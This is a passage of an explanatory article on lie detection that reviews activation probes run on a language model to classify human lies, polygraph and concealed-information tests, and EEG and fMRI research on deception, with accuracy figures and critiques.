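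To check whether the buyers were simply more suspicious people, the researchers let another group request the verdict, then withheld it and refunded the money. Those who had requested it accused 28% of writers and those who had not accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. The verdict itself therefore seems to explain most of the buyers' accusations.

In a later experiment, *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026), 373 people saw a detector's verdicts on short personal stories, along with its degree of confidence. They tended to resist confident verdicts, especially accusations. When they made the final decision with a detector that was 90% accurate on its own, they were right only 76% of the time. This may not contradict the earlier result, because these participants, like the judges in the 30% group, saw the verdict whether or not they wanted it. People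 who ask for a verdict may be much more willing to act on it.

### Reading a model's activations

In 2026 the blogger philosophybear tried a method much closer to the probes used on language models. The experiment used the Miami database, in which 80 speakers each chose someone they liked and someone they disliked. Each speaker then praised both people and criticised both, producing two truths and two lies. Human judges who watched the videos classified 51.8% of the statements correctly.

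The blogger ran the transcripts through Ministral-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained only to predict how a text continues, and averaged the activations in its middle layer over each transcript. This gave 4,096 numbers per transcript. The blogger then trained one probe on the statements of praise and another on the criticisms, using the same formula as the probes in the previous section. Each test used only speakers who did not appear in the training examples.

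The probes classified 238 of 318 statements correctly (74.8%), excluding one speaker's faulty pair. They wrongly flagged about a quarter of the true statements as lies. With a sample this small, chance could shift the overall figure by about five percentage points either way.

In a second test, the probe compared two statements by the same speaker, either both praise or both criticism, and picked the one more likely to be a lie. It was right for 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%). A third test added labels for the speaker's other two statements, and accuracy rose to 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%). The blogger also tried a classifier that used only word frequencies and asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to judge the pairs directly.

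| Test | Probe on activations | Word frequencies | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single statements | 74.8% | 67.3% | not tested |
| Pairs by one speaker | 87.4% | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| Pairs, with two other statements labelled | 94.3% | 85.4% | not tested |

Only the first row is comparable with the human score of 51.8%, because the human judges saw one video at a time. Even then, the probes had an advantage over both the judges and ChatGPT, because they had trained on about 140 labelled statements of each kind. ChatGPT's lower score on the pairs shows that a model asked for a verdict may miss information that a trained probe can find, but the training examples may explain some of the gap.

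Picking the lie out of a pair is also easier than judging a single statement, even when the two statements come from different speakers. A detector's accuracy on random pairs of a lie and a truth is its AUC. If the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that classifies 74.8% of single statements correctly has an AUC of about 83%. Comparing statements from the same speaker would then add only the remaining four or five points of the 87.4%. It helps because a speaker's habits, such as a fondness for strong language, affect both scores and largely cancel out.

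Word frequencies alone gave about 70% of the probe's advantage over guessing on single statements, and did about as well as the best fine-tuned model that Miah and colleagues tested on the same database. Philosophybear suggests that the Miami statements are unusually easy to classify because everyone is talking about the same subject, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences in wording. On a collection of lies embedded in true stories, word frequencies scored only 55%.

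### Why the highest score is provisional

The third test gives the classifier information about how a particular speaker lies. Suppose Anna has praised two people, and the classifier has to decide which statement is false. It already knows which of her two criticisms was the lie. Subtracting the activations for her true criticism from those for her false one gives a direction, *d*, that is specific to Anna. If *D* is the difference between the activations for her two statements of praise, the classifier calculates

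*D*·*d* ÷ ‖*d*‖,

where ‖*d*‖ is the length of *d*. The result measures how far the difference between the statements of praise points along Anna's direction. A second regression combines this number with the original probe's score.

This procedure might accidentally reveal the answer, letting the classifier succeed without detecting any sign of lying. Anna's false criticism and her true praise are both about the person she likes. If the activations show that both statements describe the same person, perhaps because both mention a roommate, the label on the criticism also identifies the true praise.

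To check for this, philosophybear tried to use the activations to match statements about the same person. This worked for 21 of 79 speakers, when guessing would have worked for about 26. That makes an accidental giveaway less likely, but the blogger accepts that the check may not settle the matter and calls the result provisional. The margin of error, from 89.5% to 97.4%, accounts for the small number of pairs but not for a giveaway of this kind.

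### Hidden feelings

A probe trained only on praise did worse than chance on criticism, and vice versa. A probe that had learned nothing general would have scored about 50%. Scoring lower means that the feature it had learned was also present in the new statements but had the opposite relationship to lying.

Philosophybear's explanation is that the probes detect how positive a speaker feels. When the blogger examined the activations, the four kinds of statement seemed to fall along a single line, from most to least positive. The numbers in this table are invented to show the order.

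| Statement | Speaker's real feeling | Positivity |
|---|---|---|
| True praise | Likes the person | 4 |
| False praise | Dislikes the person | 3 |
| False criticism | Likes the person | 2 |
| True criticism | Dislikes the person | 1 |

False praise is less positive than true praise, so a probe trained on praise learns to associate low positivity with lying. Given one true and one false criticism, it wrongly picks the true one as the lie because its positivity score is lower (1). Speakers seem to have let some of their real feelings show, which made their false praise a little cool and their false criticism a little mild.

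This may also help explain why models do badly when asked whether someone is lying. In one example from *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a model treated superlatives such as "the sweetest person I've met" as a possible sign of deception. If philosophybear is right, warmer praise in this database is more likely to be sincere.

A detector of hidden feelings can expose some lies. If Anna says she likes her boss but her wording suggests she doesn't, there is reason to doubt her. That would make the method attractive to governments that want to know what people really think of them. But the method depends on knowing which feeling would make the statement false. Someone who lies about where they parked the car may have no relevant feelings, and a truthful witness may have strong ones. Brain scans raise the same problem because they too may detect something that only sometimes accompanies a lie.

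### Why unrelated questions are unlikely to work on people

The unrelated-questions detector needs only yes-or-no answers, so an interviewer could ask a person the same 48 questions. But its success with language models probably depends on how they produce text. A model learns to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. If the text falsely claims that the Eiffel Tower is in London, the model may continue it as a dishonest, careless or joking speaker would. A model that continues in that character will answer other questions differently too.

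This would explain why one lie affected answers on so many subjects, including nonsensical ones, though Pacchiardi and colleagues did not establish that it is why their detector works. People have no comparable tendency to stay in character. A man who lies about an affair does not become more likely to give the wrong capital of France, and answering easy questions correctly may help him seem honest. He would also remember the earlier questions, unlike a model that is reset after each one.

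Some interviewing techniques make human lies easier to detect by making the interview more demanding. Keeping a false story consistent takes mental effort, and a demanding interview leaves a liar with less attention for it. According to Loconte and colleagues' 2026 review, such techniques raise accuracy from 56% in standard interviews to 71%.

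## What can the polygraph and tests for hidden knowledge detect?

The polygraph measures bodily responses during an interview. Examiners can use it to look for signs that a suspect is lying about a crime, or that the suspect recognises details only someone involved would know. Most look for lying, although many researchers think testing for recognition has a sounder basis.

### The comparison question test

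A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, while a person answers yes-or-no questions. A strong reaction to a single question means little, because some people sweat more than others and nearly everyone is nervous during a test. Examiners therefore compare how strongly the same person reacts to different questions.

In the oldest polygraph format, examiners compare a suspect's reactions to questions about a crime with reactions to trivial questions, such as "Is today Monday?" An innocent suspect will probably also react more to a question about a bank robbery than to a trivial one. Even Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who supports polygraph testing, rejects this format in *The Polygraph*, a debate with the psychologist Aldert Vrij recorded by CREST, a British security research centre.

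The comparison question test adds questions that should worry innocent people too. Suppose someone has stolen money from an office, and an examiner is testing an employee called Tom. The examiner first interviews Tom, going through the questions and trying to convince him that the machine will catch any lie. The National Research Council notes that this interview often includes a demonstration in which the person lies about something unimportant and the examiner "detects" the lie, sometimes by a trick.

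The test usually has three relevant questions, such as "Did you take the money from the office?", and three comparison questions, such as "Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?" Almost everyone has, but the examiner leads Tom to believe that admitting it would make him look like the thief, so he will probably say no, either lying or feeling unsure of his answer. In another version, the examiner tells him to lie when answering the comparison questions.

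The examiner then compares Tom's reactions to the two types of question. In a common scoring system, the examiner scores each comparison from −3 to +3, with a negative score if Tom reacted more strongly to the relevant question. A total well below zero counts as deceptive, one well above zero as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive.

The test assumes that a guilty Tom will react more to the relevant questions because they threaten him more. If he is innocent, he can truthfully deny the theft, so the comparison questions should bother him more.

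### How a truthful person fails

An innocent person may well find the relevant questions more frightening. If Tom could lose his job over the missing money, he has good reason to fear the question about it, even though his answer is true. This table uses invented numbers to show how his fear affects the result.

| Person tested | Reaction to relevant questions | Reaction to comparison questions | Result |
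|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, afraid of being caught | 8 | 5 | Fails, correctly |
| Innocent, not worried about the theft | 3 | 5 | Passes, correctly |
| Innocent, afraid of being blamed | 8 | 5 | Fails, wrongly |
| Guilty, more worried about past thefts | 4 | 6 | Passes, wrongly |

A frightened innocent person produces the same recordings as a frightened thief, so a more precise machine would not tell them apart. For this reason, the National Research Council expected further investment in polygraph technique to bring only modest improvements. It also cited evidence that truthful people may show the reactions expected of liars if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

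The examiner's beliefs can make this worse. According to Vrij, examiners who think a suspect is guilty put more emphasis on the relevant questions, which makes the suspect more likely to fail. Those who think the suspect is innocent emphasise the comparison questions instead.

Grubin replies that the test measures reactions linked to memory and mental effort, not a "lie response". People react more strongly, he says, to something they have experienced than to a mere accusation. If so, innocent people would be safer than the table suggests. But the National Research Council found no serious effort to establish what the test measures. Ben-Shakhar, Gamer and colleagues later rejected an attempt to fill this gap with research on attention and brain imaging (*Preliminary Process Theory does not validate the Comparison Question Test*).

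### The 2003 review

Arguments about accuracy still usually start with the Council's review. It used 57 studies, all about specific incidents and mostly laboratory experiments with staged crimes. The median AUC was 86% in 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 tests, and 89% in seven sets from real investigations.

Results varied widely between studies. At thresholds that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the test caught every liar in some studies and only 43% in one. The National Research Council tried to explain the variation by the type of test, the quality of the study and several other factors, with little success.

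The Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents detect lies "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people with no training in how to beat them. It also thought the published accuracy figures were too high. Medical tests usually perform worse in ordinary use than in early trials, and polygraph studies had further problems because volunteers in a staged crime have little to lose and examiners in real cases often know the evidence before they begin.

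Accuracy is almost certainly lower when employers use the polygraph to screen staff. The questions are vague because they don't concern a particular incident. For example, an employee may be asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two people who have committed the same minor infraction may disagree about whether it counts, and react differently to the question.

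Screening also has the base-rate problem described earlier. In the Council's example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees, a higher threshold would cut the false alarms from about 1,600 to 39, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. In 2006 the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped giving screening tests unless there was a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

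### The dispute since 2003

Defenders of the comparison question test think later research supports it. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, combined 138 sets of results containing 11,053 decisions and estimated a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 84% and an AUC of 91%. But they warned that such pooled figures are unreliable because the studies used different thresholds. Other estimates are much lower. Simpson (2008), in *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, put the best estimate at about 75% sensitivity and 65% specificity.

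Honts and colleagues also found that the test was more accurate in studies where the people tested had more at stake. Their main measure was the correlation between guilt and the test result, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. It averaged 0.61 in studies with nothing at stake, 0.65 in those with some incentive and 0.76 in those with real consequences. They concluded that experiments, if anything, understate how well the test works in real investigations.

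But almost all the studies with real consequences were field studies, so the higher figure could come from how field researchers decide who was guilty. Among the experiments alone, the difference between studies with and without an incentive was small enough to be due to chance.

Field researchers usually rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and examiners usually get confessions by questioning people who have just failed the test. Suppose a polygraph gave random results. Half of the guilty suspects would fail, and some of those would confess under questioning. The other half would pass, and the examiner would have no reason to press them. A researcher who used only cases with a confession would find that every guilty suspect had failed, so the random test would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

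The same thing can happen with innocent suspects. If an innocent suspect passes and the next suspect fails and confesses, the confession confirms both results. If the innocent suspect fails instead, the police may stop looking and never discover the mistake.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, concluded that the research had improved little since 2003 and that the test's error rate was still unknown. Honts and colleagues reply that a thought experiment does not show that bias from relying on confessions has inflated the results. They point to two field studies that used a statistical method on pairs of people instead of confessions and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, similar to those in other field studies. Critics dispute that method too, and two studies are not many, but a large bias from confessions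 should have made the other studies look better than these two.

Wrongful convictions offer another check, since later evidence establishes that the person was innocent. Honts and colleagues cite a review of such cases in which 62.9% of polygraph tests taken before conviction supported the defendant, well below their estimated specificity of 84%. However, innocent suspects who pass a polygraph may be less likely to be convicted, so these cases probably make the test look worse than it is.

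Honts and colleagues themselves criticize how some agencies use the test. They describe 2016 court testimony that the FBI tries hard to avoid missing liars, has almost no concern for false alarms, and treats inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had earlier calculated from government data that only 17% of innocent people would avoid interrogation under this policy, while the rest would needlessly risk making a false confession.

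### Testing for recognition

In the concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken introduced in 1959, the examiner asks about details of the crime that the police have kept secret, not whether the suspect committed it. In one burglary example, the examiner asks whether the burglar came in through the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. The examiner records the suspect's reaction to each option.

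An innocent person has no reason to react more to one entrance than to another. The burglar recognises the one they used, and people tend to show an orienting response to something significant, in which they sweat more, their heart slows and their breathing is briefly suppressed. This can happen without fear. A nervous innocent person may react strongly to every option, but the examiner looks only for a consistently stronger reaction to the true options.

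An innocent person could still react most to the true option by luck. With five equally likely options, the chance of this is one in five for each question. If the test has six questions, the chance that it happens four or more times is

15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017.

The three terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six such reactions, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four questions out of six. If the examiner treats four or more as evidence of recognition, the test will wrongly flag about 1.7% of innocent people. Requiring five or more would reduce this to 0.16%, but the test would miss more guilty people. There is no similar calculation for the comparison question test, because nobody knows in advance how often innocent people will react more to the relevant questions.

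The calculation depends on choosing the options well. Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, give the example of a gun, which would stand out to anybody in a list of harmless objects. In a list with a dagger, a switchblade and a crowbar, it should stand out only to someone for whom it has a special meaning. But that person might be a gun enthusiast, or might have guessed which weapon the police have in mind.

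### How well recognition tests work

In Lykken's first experiment, the test identified 88% of the people who had committed a staged crime and wrongly flagged nobody. The National Research Council found a median AUC of 88% across 13 sets of results from concealed information tests and 85% across 37 sets from comparison question tests. That difference could be due to chance, so the concealed information test's advantage is more its clearer logic than any proven superiority in laboratory accuracy.

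*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) reports a later meta-analysis that compared several measurements. The meta-analysis expressed accuracy as *d*, the gap between the average scores of people with and without the hidden knowledge, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts *d* to an AUC, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The P300 is a brain response recorded with EEG.

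| Measurement | *d* | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.88 | 73% |
| Skin conductance | 1.73 | 89% |
| P300 | 2.55 | 96% |

These figures come only from laboratory experiments. Ben-Shakhar found two field studies, both of cases investigated by the Israeli police. The tests wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects, but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The examiners used about two questions per suspect, whereas experiments with at least six did markedly better. They also gave the test right after a comparison question test, which may have weakened the suspects' reactions.

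Even a well-designed test would miss some culprits because they never noticed the details it covers. A burglar in a dark house may not remember the colour of the carpet, and the examiner can't know this when choosing the questions. Honts and colleagues argue that there is no good theory of which details of a crime people remember, and that suitable details are rarely available in real investigations.

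Leaks cause the opposite error, making innocent people appear guilty. If a newspaper reports that the burglar used the bathroom window, innocent readers may recognise that detail. In two experiments, innocent people who had learned the details reacted as strongly as guilty people when tested immediately. After a delay, they reacted less strongly than guilty people because they had forgotten more. A witness or the person who discovered the crime may also recognise every detail, and the test cannot distinguish them from the culprit.

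Police therefore have to decide early which details to keep secret, and employers cannot use the test to screen employees when there is no known event to ask about. Japan is the only country that uses it widely in criminal investigations. Its examiners carry out about 5,000 tests a year, which is only around 0.6% of the number of criminal acts the police investigate.

### Recognition in brain waves

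The P300 is a small rise in voltage at the scalp that follows something both rare and meaningful. The "P" stands for positive and the "300" for 300 milliseconds, which is about how long the response takes to start, although it can take up to a second.

In a typical test, the suspect watches words or pictures appear one at a time on a screen. Most are irrelevant, such as weapons not used in the crime. A few are probes, such as the weapon that was used. Others are targets, for which the suspect must press a different button. Everyone should produce a P300 for the targets, so the examiner can check that the suspect is paying attention and that the recording is good enough. Only someone who recognises the probes should also produce one for them.

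A single P300 is hard to see against the brain's other activity, so the examiner repeats each item many times and averages the recordings. A computer then repeatedly draws random samples of the recordings and counts how often the average response to the probes is larger than the average response to the irrelevant items. If this happens in, for example, at least 90% of the samples, the examiner concludes that the suspect recognises the probes.

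Rissman and Murphy report that in studies, this method often classifies more than 85% of people correctly, and occasionally all of them, compared with 80% to 90% for measures of sweat, breathing and heart rate. But 80% of the P300 studies in the meta-analysis that Ben-Shakhar describes came from one laboratory. Innocent people may also still recognize details that have leaked, and guilty people may still fail to recognize details they never noticed, because EEG changes only how the examiner measures recognition.

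Police have rarely used the EEG test for hidden knowledge. In 1999 Lawrence Farwell, who promotes a version called "brain fingerprinting", tested a murder suspect for a sheriff in Missouri. Farwell reported that the man's brain responses indicated knowledge of the crime, and the man soon pleaded guilty. One guilty plea cannot show how often the test would be wrong. Police in India have also used a related EEG test on suspects.

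### How governments use polygraphs now

Academic criticism of the polygraph has had little effect on governments. According to Iacono (2024), in *Psychology and the lie detector industry*, governments have increased their screening of employees and now commonly test sex offenders, while concealed information tests are hardly used in the field. He thinks one of the main purposes of polygraph testing is to get people to confess.

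In 2026 the US Department of Defense used polygraphs on an unusually large scale to look for leakers. After the media reported classified details of US weapons stockpiles, investigators tested several dozen people, including some of the country's highest-ranking military officials. Two sources told CBS News that none of them failed the questions about leaking (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, 2026). *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) also describes a search for people who had leaked to journalists.

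Even 36 truthful people would be unlikely to all pass an ordinary comparison question test. If the test wrongly failed 10% of truthful people, the chance of all 36 passing would be only about 2%. The examiners may have set a lenient threshold, or questioned people about their reactions and retested them until they passed. In either case, the results are weak evidence about whether one of the 36 was the leaker. The National Research Council had warned that screening programmes in which very few people fail will miss most of the liars.

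The tests may still discourage leaks. Schneid (2026) observes in *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* that they show how far the Pentagon is willing to go to stop leaks. But O'Neill (2026), drawing on 27 years at the CIA, warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* against the certainty that polygraph tests can seem to offer.

The Pentagon has also sought $30.3 million over five years for a "Polygraph+" programme, which would use AI and sensors that work at a distance. Critics quoted in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) argue that using AI to analyse speech, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing and will compound the polygraph's errors. A classifier trained on polygraph recordings would also face the problem in the table above, where a frightened innocent person and a frightened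 thief produce the same measurements.

In the UK, probation services have given sex offenders compulsory polygraph tests nationwide since 2014. They also test domestic abusers and terrorist offenders who are under supervision after prison and thought to be high risk. Courts do not use the results as evidence of guilt. Supporters point to what offenders reveal during the tests. In the debate recorded by CREST, Grubin described a study of volunteers in which areas using the polygraph had about five times as many new disclosures relevant to managing the offenders. Some disclosures in an earlier pilot, such as the grooming of young children, required immediate action.

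Vrij accepts that the tests produce more disclosures but says they have no effect on reoffending. He also points out that the polygraph usually comes after the other interviews, and that whichever interview comes last is likely to produce something new. A good interview without a polygraph might do as well.

The disclosures may not depend on the machine's accuracy either, because people who believe a polygraph will expose them have a reason to confess whether or not they are right. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than during a fake one they believe is real.

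## How accurately do brain scans tell lies from truth?

Researchers who turned to fMRI around 2000 hoped to measure the mental effort of lying, so that they would not mistake fear for lying as polygraph examiners can. They assumed that people normally answer questions truthfully, which *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes as a basic assumption of several kinds of lie detection. A liar must hold back the true answer and compose a believable alternative, which should take extra effort. Regions in the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes behind them help people control their responses and keep information in mind, so these regions should be more active during a lie.

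If this hypothesis is right, a scan could detect a liar who feels no fear or guilt. But a well-rehearsed lie would be harder to detect, because it would take less effort. In an early fMRI experiment, memorised lies did produce less activity than unrehearsed ones in all but one of the regions linked to lying.

### The hidden card

*Brain Activity during Simulated Deception* (Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues, 2002), one of the first fMRI studies of lying, set the pattern for many later ones. The researchers asked 23 volunteers to choose one of three sealed envelopes. Unknown to the volunteers, every envelope contained $20 and the five of clubs. They memorised the card and hid it in a pocket. The researchers told them they could keep the money if they concealed the card's identity from a computer that would analyse their brain activity.

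In the scanner, the volunteers saw playing cards one at a time, most with the question "Do you have this card?" They pressed a button to answer "no", which was a lie for the five of clubs and the truth for the two of hearts. These two cards appeared 16 times each, and other cards appeared twice each to make the sequence seem random. The ten of spades came with a different question, whose answer was "yes", so that volunteers had to keep reading the questions. The session lasted 22 minutes, with a new card every 15 seconds.

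An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures each one. For each volunteer, a computer estimated how strongly every voxel responded to the five of clubs and to the two of hearts, then subtracted one response from the other. The researchers looked for places where the average difference across volunteers was too large to be due to chance.

Langleben and colleagues excluded four people who had moved too much and one who had answered wrongly throughout. In the other 18, two areas were more active during lies. One was near the midline at the front of the brain and included part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which is active when people choose between conflicting responses. The other was on the left side, extending from the edge of the prefrontal cortex into the parietal lobe. No area was more active during truthful answers, and none of the volunteers reported feeling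 anxious. The researchers concluded that lying involves suppressing the truth, but the five of clubs may also have stood out because it was the only card the volunteers had been given.

### From an average to a verdict

This experiment compared averages for a group. It did not test whether a scan could identify a liar or show which of a person's answers was a lie.

Suppose lying increases activity in some region by 1 unit on average, but the increase varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 units. In a study of 36 people, the standard error of the average is 2 ÷ √36, or 0.33. The average increase is three times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the increases follow a bell curve, 31% of people have *less* activity there when they lie. Anyone who used the region to decide which of a person's two answers was the lie would be wrong almost a third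 of the time. Scanning more people would give a more precise estimate of the average but would not reduce that error rate.

Judging one answer is harder still, because a single brain response is very noisy. Averaging 24 responses to the same question reduces random noise to about a fifth, but the person must answer the question 24 times.

### Verdicts on single answers

Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), in *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, changed the card experiment to make the lie and the truth more alike. Each envelope contained two cards, the five of clubs and the seven of spades, and the volunteer chose which one to deny having and which to admit having. The volunteers also had someone to deceive, because one researcher told them to lie about a card and another, who ran the scan, told them to answer truthfully.

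Among the 22 men in the main analysis, no brain area was significantly more active during lies than during truthful answers about the other card. Several areas were more active during the truthful answers, which also took longer (0.81 seconds compared with 0.72). The extra-effort hypothesis predicts the opposite. The likely reason for this result is that volunteers had to answer "yes" to one card and "no" to all the others, so they had to watch for the card that required a truthful "yes". Half of them said they had deliberately concentrated on it.

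Brain activity still differed enough between the two cards to help classify answers. The researchers combined measurements from 14 brain regions using logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a language-model probe. The resulting classifier labeled 78% of single answers correctly, with an AUC of 85%. In four additional volunteers, it labeled 76.5% correctly, missing 31% of the lies and wrongly flagging 16% of the truthful answers.

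Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues (2005), in *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods*, reanalysed the scans of the same 22 men with a pattern classifier, a program trained to distinguish mental states by activity across many parts of the brain at once. They divided the brain into 560 cubes, each 16 millimetres wide, much larger than a voxel. Their classifier could, for example, treat high activity in one cube as a sign of lying only when activity in another was low, which a linear classifier cannot do because it only adds up weighted measurements.

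| Method | Accuracy on single answers |
|---|---|
| Most informative single cube | 63.1% |
| Linear classifier using all the cubes | 65.6% |
| Logistic regression on 14 regions | 78.0% |
| Non-linear pattern classifier using all the cubes | 87.9% |

These figures are not fully comparable. The logistic regression was tested on the same answers used to fit it, although a statistical correction for this lowered its score by less than one percentage point. The non-linear classifier scored 99% on its training examples and 87.9% on answers held back from training. However, the training set included other answers by the same men, so the 87.9% does not show how well the classifier would work on someone whose answers it was not trained on.

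Davatzikos and colleagues therefore ran another test, training the classifier on 21 men and testing it on the one left out. This time they combined each man's 24 lies into one average image and his 24 truthful answers into another. The classifier labelled 39 of the 44 images correctly, or 88.6%. People who say that fMRI can detect lies with 88% accuracy often mean this result, but it applies to averages of 24 answers. For single answers from new people, the best evidence in the two papers is the 76.5% from four volunteers.

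Even these figures may have little to do with lying. Every lie in the experiment was a "no" and every truthful answer in the comparison was a "yes". Only one card in ten called for a "yes", so a classifier could have done well by detecting a rare response or a different button press.

### Verdicts on people

F. Andrew Kozel and colleagues developed a test to detect lies in individual people. They told volunteers to "steal" either a ring or a watch, put it in a locker and deny having taken either. In the scanner, the volunteers answered questions about the ring, the watch, neutral facts and minor wrongdoing. A computer counted how many voxels in three chosen regions were more active for the ring questions than for the neutral ones, then did the same for the watch. The researchers judged the volunteer to be lying about the object with the higher count.

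The researchers chose the regions using scans of 30 people, then tested the method on 31 others. It was right about 28 of them (90%). Kozel, Laken and colleagues repeated the test with a different scanner in another city in *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception* (2009). This time the method was right about 25 of 29 people (86%), with a margin of error from 68% to 96%. Laken ran Cephos, a company that had licensed the method and planned to sell it, but the analysis was almost entirely automatic and he did not know which object each person had taken.

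This is a rare successful replication in fMRI lie detection. But everyone tested was lying, so the study didn't test whether the method could clear someone who was telling the truth. The computer only had to decide which of two objects the lie was about, and guessing would have been right half the time. As with the pairs of statements in the Miami database, comparing two answers from the same person also removes many of the differences between people.

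A more realistic experiment gave much worse results. In *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (2009), Kozel, Johnson and colleagues had one group of volunteers damage and steal compact discs containing incriminating video, and pick up an envelope. Another group did neither. The researchers told everyone to say they had picked up the envelope but had not sabotaged anything, so the guilty group lied about the sabotage and the innocent group lied only about the envelope.

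The test flagged all the guilty people, but also 67% of the innocent ones. In the screening example with 10 liars among 10,000 people, it would flag the 10 liars and about 6,700 others. These results also came from a favourable sample. The researchers counted only the roughly 25 volunteers for whom the ring-or-watch test, given as a check, had produced the right answer.

The ring-or-watch test itself was right only 71% of the time in this experiment. In the replication paper, Kozel and colleagues suggest several reasons: they had shortened the test by removing the questions about minor wrongdoing, the volunteers may have been tired, and they were not offered money for fooling the researchers. If such small changes can reduce accuracy from about 90% to 71%, the accuracy of one version of a test is a poor guide to the accuracy of another.

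Because the sabotage test missed no liars, Kozel and colleagues concluded that it could help rule out a suspect but could not establish guilt. However, the group was too small to show that the test rarely misses liars. A test that misses 10% of liars would still catch every liar in a group of ten about 35% of the time.

### Brain scans against the polygraph

The most direct comparison with the polygraph came from the University of Pennsylvania in 2016. Researchers asked 28 people to secretly write down a number from 3 to 8. Each person then had a brain scan and a polygraph test two hours apart, and half had the scan first. In each test, they denied having written any of the numbers, so exactly one of their answers about the numbers from 3 to 8 was a lie.

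Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years of experience, studied the polygraph charts. Three neuroscientists who had never worked on deception studied printed maps of brain activity after 15 minutes of training. Both groups knew that every participant was hiding a number, but not which number. A random guess would have been right one time in six.

The polygraph examiners were right 70% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists who read the fMRI scans were right 87% of the time, which made them 24% more likely to find the number. When each team decided by majority vote, the polygraph team identified 20 of the 28 numbers and the fMRI team identified 24.

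The scans' advantage over the polygraph is less certain than it looks, because the three readers on each team judged the same 28 people and usually agreed. By majority verdict, both teams were right about 17 people, only the scan team was right about seven, only the polygraph team was right about three, and neither was right about one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur by chance about a third of the time.

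When the two teams chose the same number, they were always right. The researchers suggested that using both methods might reduce false accusations. But two teams that are often right and err independently will rarely choose the same wrong number out of six. Only one person was misidentified by both teams, and the teams chose different numbers for that person.

The experiment also had no truthful participants, so it could not measure how often either method would accuse an innocent person. The scan readers' reported specificity of 97% refers only to numbers that a participant had not written down. The low stakes may have put the polygraph at a disadvantage, since it depends more on bodily arousal. In Healthline's *Can A Brain Scan Tell If You're Lying?*, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely says he would feel much better about the result if five different teams replicated it. Even then,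 he adds, people who know they are research subjects and lie on instruction may look very different from people who lie in real life.

### How far the studies agree

Individual fMRI studies are small, so it matters whether they find the same regions. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 321 peaks of activity from 23 studies that compared lies with truthful answers. The peaks overlapped more than chance would predict in several areas, including the sides of the prefrontal cortex, the lower parietal lobe and the anterior insula, a fold of tissue beneath the frontal lobe. These are broadly the regions that the extra-effort hypothesis predicts.

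But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies. These regions are also active when people pay attention or try to remember something, so activity there does not prove that someone is lying. Most of the studies reported only group averages. In those that gave verdicts on individuals, accuracy ranged from 69% to 100%, which is too wide a range to support a single estimate for fMRI in general.

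Nearly all the volunteers were healthy young adults, and other people may not show the same pattern of brain activity. In a study of criminal offenders with antisocial personality disorder, a condition associated with frequent lying, many did not show the typical frontal activity when told to lie. Such offenders are among the people police would be most likely to test.

Some evidence suggests that frontal regions contribute to lying rather than merely being active during it. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector (2013)* describes experiments in which researchers changed activity in parts of the frontal lobe by stimulating the brain through the skull. In one, people gave untruthful answers more slowly, and in another, which targeted a neighbouring area, they became better at lying. Such experiments can show that a region influences lying, but the same region can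 also be active for many other reasons.

The 2013 review concluded that fMRI lie detection did not meet basic scientific or legal standards. The Pennsylvania researchers were more hopeful in 2016, and called for larger trials with truthful participants and realistic stakes. In *Castles in the Sky?* (2026), Rustad and Brennen judged that fMRI was still unsuitable as a lie detector. Their reasons included its current accuracy, doubts about the reliability of fMRI itself, and how easily an uncooperative person can use countermeasures. They also stressed the difficulty of using group results to judge whether a specific statement by a specific person is a lie.

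### Brain activity before a lie

Some recent research uses EEG to look for signs that a person is preparing to lie. EEG is fast enough to separate the preparation from the answer, which is difficult with the slower signal from fMRI.

In *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution*, Schnuerch, Schmuck and Gibbons (2024) cued 44 people before each item to answer either truthfully or falsely. The cue to lie produced stronger brain responses associated with attention, including a form of the P300 used in tests for hidden knowledge. It also produced stronger signs of preparation before the item appeared, including a slow change in voltage and a drop in alpha waves, which are usually stronger when the brain is less engaged.

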